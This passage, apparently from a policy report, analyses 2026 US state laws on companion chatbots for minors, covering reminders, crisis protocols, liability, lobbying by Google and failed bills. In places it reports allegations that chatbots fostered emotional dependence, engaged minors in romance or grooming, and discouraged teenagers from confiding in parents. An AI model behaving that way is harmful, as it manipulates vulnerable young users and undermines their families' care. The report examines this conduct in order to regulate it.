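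Washington's rule on sexual content covers both explicit content and "suggestive dialogue". Idaho's covers explicit images, statements that the minor should engage in explicit conduct, statements that sexually objectify the minor, and innuendo. An explicit written story about other people might not clearly fit any of Idaho's categories.

Washington requires operators to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age. Oregon, Georgia and Idaho require this only for minors, but their laws also cover claims to be sentient.

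**Dependence and rewards.** In Washington and Georgia, operators must try to stop a chatbot from encouraging a minor to keep secrets from her parents, isolating her from other people, or acting hurt when she tries to leave. Oregon also restricts emotional pressure on a user who wants to leave, but does not mention secrets. It goes further on rewards by restricting any system of rewards or affirmations meant to maximise the time a minor spends with the chatbot, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise". A badge for every seventh consecutive day of use could therefore break Oregon's rule. Idaho bars only points and similar rewards given at unpredictable intervals, so its rule would allow the badge.

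Most of these rules require an operator to take "reasonable measures", so a single flirtatious reply does not prove a violation. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 on what counts as reasonable. According to Tobey and colleagues, reasonableness would depend on which safeguards were available and how well the company tested its chatbot, monitored it and fixed problems.

Connecticut's test is stricter than Washington's. An operator may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A filter that stops most romantic replies might be enough in Washington but not in Connecticut, because the remaining failures may still be foreseeable.

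Some laws also give families control over the chatbot's settings. Georgia requires tools that let a minor or parent limit notifications and turn off any relationship features. A Nebraska Legislature committee summary describes privacy and account tools for minors and their parents. Idaho requires such tools for parents of children under 13, but for parents of older minors only "as appropriate based on relevant risks".

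### Reminders and crisis protocols

When the duties towards minors apply, Washington and Georgia require an hourly reminder that the chatbot is not human. For other users, they require one every three hours. The text that Georgia's legislature passed makes the reminder hourly for minors, although MultiState lists the interval as three hours for everyone. Oregon requires a reminder every three hours for minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Idaho lets operators show minors a permanent notice instead of repeating the reminder.

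The other six states' intervals in the table come from the Future of Privacy Forum. Colorado's interval may be more flexible than it appears, because Colorado Legislative Council Staff describe the notices to minors as persistent, repetitive or responsive.

| State | Reminder for a minor | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Every three hours | Operators must estimate users' ages |
| Connecticut | Hourly | Operators may not offer minors a chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms |
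| Georgia | Hourly | Operators must use age assurance before sexually explicit features |
| Hawaii | Hourly | Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts |
| Idaho | Permanent notice, or every three hours | Duties towards minors cover account holders only |
| Iowa | Every three hours | Operators must know or be reasonably certain that the user is a minor |
| Nebraska | Every three hours | Built-in chatbots are exempt |
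| Oregon | Every three hours, with a suggested break | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Rhode Island | Every three hours | No extra duties towards minors |
| Washington | Hourly | No general exemption for built-in chatbots |

The crisis protocols cover users of every age, so they apply even when an operator does not know that a user is a minor. Idaho requires only a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service. In Washington, the protocol must also cover self-harm and eating disorders, and prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. The protocols in Connecticut and Rhode Island must cover threats to other people as well.

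Oregon's law requires the most of operators after a chatbot refers a user to crisis services. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the operator must provide further intervention based on clinical best practice. For users under 25, the chatbot may offer a youth peer-support line instead of 988. Georgia also requires escalation procedures but doesn't require them to follow clinical best practice.

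### Who can sue, and for how much

Oregon's law lets people sue if a violation causes them a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact". A successful plaintiff receives the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and the court may add legal fees. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* (2026) argues that this changes companies' incentives from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay". Its description of a right for "any user" is too broad, since the plaintiff must show an injury. The law does not define what counts as a single violation. If a court counted each romantic message separately, 40 messages to one injured teenager would lead to damages of at least $40,000.

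Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under its existing consumer-protection act, which lets private plaintiffs sue. According to LexBlog, they cannot recover statutory damages, which are fixed sums awarded without proof of the size of the loss. So families may find it harder to recover money there than in Oregon.

In Georgia, the attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per knowing violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for each affected user. A knowing failure that affected 100 minors for 30 days could therefore bring up to $30 million in penalties. The attorney general may give a first-time offender 30 days to fix the problem, but not for knowing misconduct or for violations involving self-harm or the sexual exploitation of a minor.

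Idaho also leaves enforcement to its attorney general and expressly rules out private suits. The penalty is $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if they are greater.

States can already sue chatbot companies under older consumer laws. Kentucky has sued Character.AI under its law, and on 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under theirs. The eight states allege that ChatGPT harmed children and that the company misled adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. OpenAI says it has built protections for teenagers and requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

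Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the suits seek penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Florida had sued in June. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also have companion-chatbot laws, but their suits do not depend on whether those laws cover ChatGPT. Idaho's $500,000 cap covers only violations of its new act, so it does not apply to the state's suit.

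### A romantic role-play in three states

Suppose the three laws are in force, and a 15-year-old without an account opens a general-audience social-media app and starts a romantic role-play with its built-in chatbot.

Washington's law probably covers a chatbot that can sustain a relationship across several conversations, even if it does not remember a particular user. The operator has the same duties whether or not the user has an account. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop romantic interactions and must remind the user every hour that the chatbot is not human. If a user types "I'm 15" and only the company's software has read the message, a court may have to decide whether the company "knows" the user's age. If the operator does not know that a user is a minor, the user gets the same protections as an adult, including the crisis protocol.

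Idaho's act exempts the chatbot as a feature of another application, so the company has no duties under the act. Even if the chatbot were a separate product, the ban on romance would not protect the user, because it covers only minors with an account or profile.

Georgia has no general exemption for built-in chatbots, but the state must first show that this one meets the three-part definition. The company could argue that it does not, because the chatbot does not retain information about logged-out users between sessions. The state could reply that the definition concerns the system's design, and that the chatbot does retain information about users who log in. If the law applies, the company must take reasonable measures against the romance once it should have known that the user was a minor. It must check the user's age beforehand only if the chatbot may generate sexually explicit content.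 If the company violates these requirements, the attorney general can sue, but the law creates no private right of action.

### New Hampshire and Tennessee

Two other measures have a reputation for making it a crime to train a chatbot in certain ways. As enacted, neither does.

Under New Hampshire's HB 143, in force since 1 January 2026, an operator commits a misdemeanour if it knowingly directs a message to a child with the intent to encourage the child to "imminently" engage in certain acts, including sexually explicit conduct, illegal drug use, self-harm and violent crime (New Hampshire General Court, *Endangering Welfare of Child or Incompetent*). A prosecutor would find knowledge and intent hard to prove if a chatbot wrote the message and nobody at the company knew about it. The provision covers only services whose "sole purpose" is open-ended AI conversation, and exempts chatbots that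 are part of games or streaming.

The civil provisions of the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 143* (2025) contradict each other. The bill's title refers to a private right of action, and the bill makes operators liable to a child or parent for at least $1,000 per violation, but it gives the attorney general the "sole right of action". The attorney general must give the company 90 days to fix the problem before suing.

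The original version of Tennessee's SB 1493 would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to "provide emotional support" through open-ended conversation, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. That could have covered general assistants as well as companions. Legislators replaced the text with an order for a study, and the governor signed the bill on 22 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy (2026), a bill-tracking service. The state's advisory commission on intergovernmental relations (TACIR) must report by 31 January 2027 on AI's risks and how to reduce them.

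### Evidence that the duties work

There is little direct evidence so far, because only Hawaii's law is in force. Companies already use some of the same measures voluntarily. OpenAI says ChatGPT has break reminders, parental controls and limits on content for teenagers. The suits against OpenAI still allege serious harm, but allegations cannot show how often the safeguards fail or how many people they help. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) describes developers' safeguards as prone to failure, sometimes because users deliberately get round them.

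Hourly reminders that a chatbot is not human will reach only some teenagers. OpenAI says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, so a typical user would see the first notice but never an hourly reminder. Heavy users, who may be most at risk, would see the reminders. But the reminders may not change much for a teenager who already knows the companion is a machine and still depends on it.

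Washington, Oregon and Georgia require operators to publish how many crisis referrals they make each year. These figures will show that protocols are in use, but a low number could mean either that few users were in crisis or that the software missed many of them. The figures also won't show whether anyone called the helpline. Researchers would need to follow what happens to users after a referral to learn that, and none of the three laws requires this follow-up.

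## Why some bills passed and others failed

In 2026, bills aimed at the gravest harms became law far more often than bills aimed at designs that keep minors emotionally attached. This pattern appears in *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker that the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen last updated on 23 June 2026. The tracker sorts bills mainly by whether they protect minors from "extreme harms" or from "manipulative features".

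The table shows counts for the tracker's five largest classes, excluding California and New York. It lists Hawaii's SB 3001 as enacted because the governor signed it three weeks after the tracker's update.

| Public Citizen's class | Enacted | Failed, withdrawn or vetoed | Pending, carried over or merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme harms | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Manipulative features | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| Manipulative features, unless a parent consents | 0 | 11 | 0 |
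| Data privacy | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Child safety plan | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Washington's HB 2225 is the only bill in the second row that passed. Georgia's law is the only one in the "some manipulative features" category. Most "extreme harms" bills also failed, but some of those failures mean little because Connecticut, Iowa, Nebraska and Washington each dropped one or more bills in the same year that they passed another.

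Public Citizen, which promotes a model bill, defined these classes, so they reflect an advocate's view of which laws are strong. They are also rough. Public Citizen puts Oregon's law under "extreme harms" although the law restricts rewards and emotional pressure on users who want to leave. Its tracker lists Tennessee's SB 1493 as a ban on training manipulative chatbots, but the version that passed only orders a study.

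### Google and the six similar bills

Who helped write the bills may partly explain the outcomes. In March 2026, *Six states, one playbook*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with Oregon's SB 1546. The six bills had much the same structure as Oregon's but were more favourable to companies in three ways. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. They also limited who could sue, and they worded the duties towards minors so that a company might avoid them if it did not know a user's age.

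Five of the six bills became law, and Arizona's governor vetoed the sixth. Transformer expected Nebraska's LB 1185 to die in committee, but legislators added it to LB 525, which also deals with farm data.

Google said it supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Transformer inferred from the similar wording of all six bills that someone had coordinated them. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered its questions about the exemptions or Google's role. NPR made a stronger claim in the headline of its September investigation, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*.

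Hawaii's records show what such drafting can involve. Google's written testimony of 10 February, in the same file as Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), supported SB 3001 and proposed changes line by line. Google asked legislators to:

- lengthen the interval between reminders from one hour to three, to match California and New York;
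- remove a clause that it read as a private right of action;
- limit the duties to people with accounts, because it said a company could not meet them for anyone else;
- remove wording that covered chatbots integrated into other products, which it said would catch Google Maps and Gemini in Google Docs;
- delay the law for a year after enactment.

Google got only part of what it requested in its testimony. By late March, the definition under debate no longer mentioned integrated systems and exempted any "feature within another software application". But the final law uses the three-part relationship test instead of that definition, requires hourly reminders for minors, and took effect on the day the governor signed it. The testimony does not prove that legislators changed the definition because Google asked.

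Google proposed wording in Hawaii that would have made some parental tools available "as appropriate based on relevant risks". The same phrase appears in Idaho's law and in the Arizona Senate's summary of its bill. The three texts very likely share a source, but legislatures often copy one another, so it is unclear who wrote the phrase first. The claim that Google wrote the original bills in all six states is therefore an inference, although its role in proposing amendments is on record.

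Google's public position is consistent with the bills. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a federal law that would ban gamified rewards and require both disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and a protocol for questions about self-harm.

Unlike Google, two trade associations, CCIA (2026) and NetChoice (2026), opposed Hawaii's bill outright. NetChoice objected to the bill's data-privacy rules, vague standards and penalties. Aidgentic, a small firm that builds on other companies' models, argued that it could not fix safety flaws inside a model it did not control.

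Hawaii's attorney general also pushed to narrow the state's bill, warning that its limits on "statements that simulate emotional dependence" and on romantic innuendo were vague and might violate the First Amendment. The office recommended replacing them, along with a restriction on claims to be human, with a narrower rule for conversations about self-harm or suicide. Bills against manipulation may also have done badly because "emotional dependence" is harder to define in a statute than sexually explicit conduct.

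### Whether a weak law is better than none

Google presents these bills as an industry-wide "responsibility floor". It told Hawaii's legislators that the law should protect children online without keeping them offline, and that Gemini already has safeguards against claims of sentience and simulated relationships. A company that already has such safeguards loses little from a law requiring them, and it may gain if smaller rivals have to add them.

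Koustubh Bagchi, a vice president of the Chamber of Progress, told Transformer that even Hawaii's standard of "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" could push companies into checking ages or collecting more data. The trade group's members include Google and OpenAI. Safety advocates concluded that a company could avoid its duties under the same standard by never finding out whether a user is a minor. The advocates have the better reading, since nothing in the standard requires a company to ask.

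In March testimony published by the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that works on AI legislation, supported the bill but wanted it to cover built-in chatbots, because exempting them would exclude Gemini and Meta AI. He also asked for a private right of action like those in California, Oregon and Washington. He said technology companies had stayed neutral on that issue in those states.

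Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a student organisation, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. He pointed out that the bill would exempt Snapchat's My AI as a feature of a messaging app, even though it sits at the top of a teenager's list of chats and remembers earlier conversations. Tobin wanted the duties to apply whenever a company "should reasonably know" that a user is a minor. He also wanted designs to be assessed by their effects, because a chatbot built to be helpful may still make a child dependent on it.

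Both men doubted that an attorney general could enforce the law alone. Hawaii's consumer-protection office gave that view some support when it asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator.

Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accused lobbyists of supplying bill text and then using proxy groups to imitate local support. Bagchi said he had not seen a model bill, but that one company was "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with legislators. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because a company that asks every state for the same provisions will produce similar laws whether or not it supplies a complete bill.

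Advocates also supply bill text. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, which the privacy group developed with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's organisation Fairplay, covers every chatbot and users of every age. It treats chatbots as products whose makers are liable for the harm they cause. It also limits what companies may do with chat logs and restricts the use of personal data to make a chatbot more companion-like. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) are named as its drafters, unlike whoever wrote the shared wording in the six state bills. They reused wording from existing laws and bills where they could, and wrote the text to survive constitutional challenges.

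Tobin mainly feared that a weak law would "cement a national status quo" because legislators would believe they had solved the problem. California and New York are evidence against this, since both passed stricter rules within about a year of their first laws. But both have large, active legislatures, and it is too early to know whether Idaho or Nebraska will revisit the issue.

### How Colorado's HB 1263 changed

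The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in February that nobody had yet registered to lobby against Colorado's bill. Representative Sean Camacho, a Denver Democrat, had introduced it after constituents told him that chatbots had "sexually groomed" their children. He and the other sponsors, including a Republican senator, had worked with technology companies on rules the companies could reasonably follow.

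The original bill required operators to tell children they were talking to AI, and barred rewards meant to make them use it more. Operators also had to offer parental controls and take reasonable measures against sexual content and statements that encourage emotional dependence. They had to refer suicidal users to help and report to the attorney general how often chatbots flagged such conversations. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1,000.

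By March, industry supported the bill and safety advocates opposed it. The House postponed the first hearing, and an anonymous source told Transformer that legislators might remove some of the exemptions.

Advocacy groups were divided when a Colorado Senate committee heard the bill on 5 May. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026), at least ten people spoke against it, including Cynthia Montoya, who had pressed for legislation after her daughter Juliana's death, and representatives of Mothers Against Media Addiction, the National Parents Union and the Social Media Victims Law Center. Supporters included the Colorado PTA, the state's Boys & Girls Clubs and the Colorado Coalition Against Sexual Assault. Children's Hospital Colorado wanted changes. No technology company appears among the speakers.

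The committee adopted two amendments, L.019 and L.020, without objection and approved the bill 5–0. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 29 May.

The clearest difference between the final act and the February bill, as the Sun described it, is that the act requires operators to estimate their users' ages. This partly answers the complaint that companies could avoid the rules by not finding out who is a minor, although the duties towards minors still apply only when the operator knows that a user is one. Public Citizen still places the act in its "extreme harms" class.

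### Bills that failed

**Arizona.** Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed HB 2311 on 19 June. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, she objected that the bill would have barred families from suing, limited their damages and restricted the state's ability to act. Only the attorney general could have sought the civil penalties, which were $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator. The bill would also have stopped the attorney general from using rules, guidance or settlements to expand a company's duties.

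The Senate passed the bill 28–0 in its last vote, and the House passed it 35–20. Idaho's governor had signed a law with the same penalties and the same bar on private suits less than three months before Hobbs rejected those provisions.

HB 2311 would still have gone beyond "extreme harms" by restricting unpredictable rewards, simulated emotional dependence and romantic role-play between adults and minors. Its unusually strong privacy rules would have barred operators from making users provide digital identification to check ages unless federal law required it.

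Two Utah bills, HB 438 and HB 286, failed. Public Citizen puts HB 438 in its "extreme harms" class and describes HB 286 as requiring a child safety plan. In a letter on 12 February, the White House told Utah's legislators that HB 286 was "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Baker Botts (2026) calls the letter the first known case of the White House directly pressing a state legislator on AI policy.

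The letter may have helped defeat HB 286, but it is hard to tell how much, because bills requiring child safety plans also failed in Illinois, Nebraska and Tennessee.

Florida's SB 482 would have restricted manipulative features unless a parent consented to them. It failed, as did three other Florida bills on the tracker.

Virginia's SB 796 passed the Senate, but legislators carried it over to 2027. It is meant to curb emotional dependence and extreme harm among users of all ages, which makes it broader than most of the bills that passed. Legislators also carried over a narrower House bill, HB 635.

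Minnesota's HF 1991 would have gone furthest by barring minors from chatbots altogether, but it failed along with the state's milder proposals. Hawaii's Department of Education also favours keeping companion chatbots away from students under 18, but none of the ten states outside California and New York has passed a law barring minors from all companion chatbots.

### Age checks, parents and the bills still pending

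Babwah Brennen finds that stronger requirements for age verification and parental supervision are more common in bills that Republicans support. Consistent with this, the tracker shows that bills letting a parent switch off the protections came from six states with Republican-controlled legislatures (Florida, Kansas, Louisiana, Missouri, Oklahoma and South Carolina) and two others, Illinois and New York. None of these bills passed.

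The split is less clear in the laws that passed. Democratic-led Colorado has a broader age-estimation duty than Republican-led Georgia, where operators need to check ages only for sexually explicit features. Arizona's Republican legislature tried to stop operators from demanding identification.

Some opposition to age checks comes from outside both parties. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the technology-policy think tank ITIF accepts the need for rules to protect children. But it argues that states are copying age verification from social-media laws, where it has worked badly, and that the checks will inconvenience adults.

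Pennsylvania's House had a similar argument in September, when it passed a chatbot bill 133–70, with 30 Republicans joining all 103 Democrats, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). The bill includes safeguards, disclosures and fines of up to $100,000 per day for each violation. Jason Ortitay, the senior Republican on the technology committee, objected that companies would have to collect more information about everyone and keep a record of which users were children. He called the bill "an important start" but wanted further changes.

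That bill went to the Republican-led Senate, which had already passed its own chatbot bill, SB 1090. The two chambers still need to agree on a single text.

Michigan's SB 760 has also passed only one chamber and is one of the few "manipulative features" bills that could still become law. Dwyer (2026), in *Supporters urge Michigan House to pass 'Kids Over Clicks' bills*, reports that on 16 October parents and legislators were still pressing the House to vote on a package covering chatbots and "addictive" social-media feeds.

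### Federal pressure

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. It set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and told the Department of Commerce to explore withholding broadband money from states that pass them. Baker Botts notes that the order cannot itself override state law, which only Congress or a federal court can do.

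The order makes an exception for child safety, which Baker Botts expects to protect the core of most chatbot bills. Laws that also cover adults, such as Oregon's, are less secure. The exception may also have limits, since the White House opposed Utah's HB 286 even though the bill required a child safety plan.

The order's exception for child safety may have influenced which bills legislators pursued. Babwah Brennen counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 39 at the same point in 2025, while child safety became a more common subject. He cautions that child safety would probably have attracted attention without the order. The deaths and lawsuits gave legislators a strong separate reason to pursue these bills.

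Congress has shown little support for a general ban on state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The administration has since asked Congress not to preempt state rules that protect children from harmful chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

Two Senate bills deal directly with chatbots and children. One is the GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill led by Republican senator Josh Hawley. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that bereaved families wrote to committee leaders before a session on the bill. The other, the CHATBOT Act from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, would require family accounts and parental consent for children under 13. It would also limit manipulative features and ban targeted advertising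 to minors, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*.

Neither Axios report mentions a clause on state law, so it is unclear whether either bill would preempt the states' rules. If a federal law has no such clause, courts generally ask whether a company can obey both sets of rules and whether the state's rule obstructs what Congress intended. An operator could probably offer family accounts and still send Washington's hourly reminders, so most of the state duties might survive. But committee staff expected to revise the CHATBOT Act, and an express preemption clause could displace even state rules that companies could easily follow alongside the federal ones.
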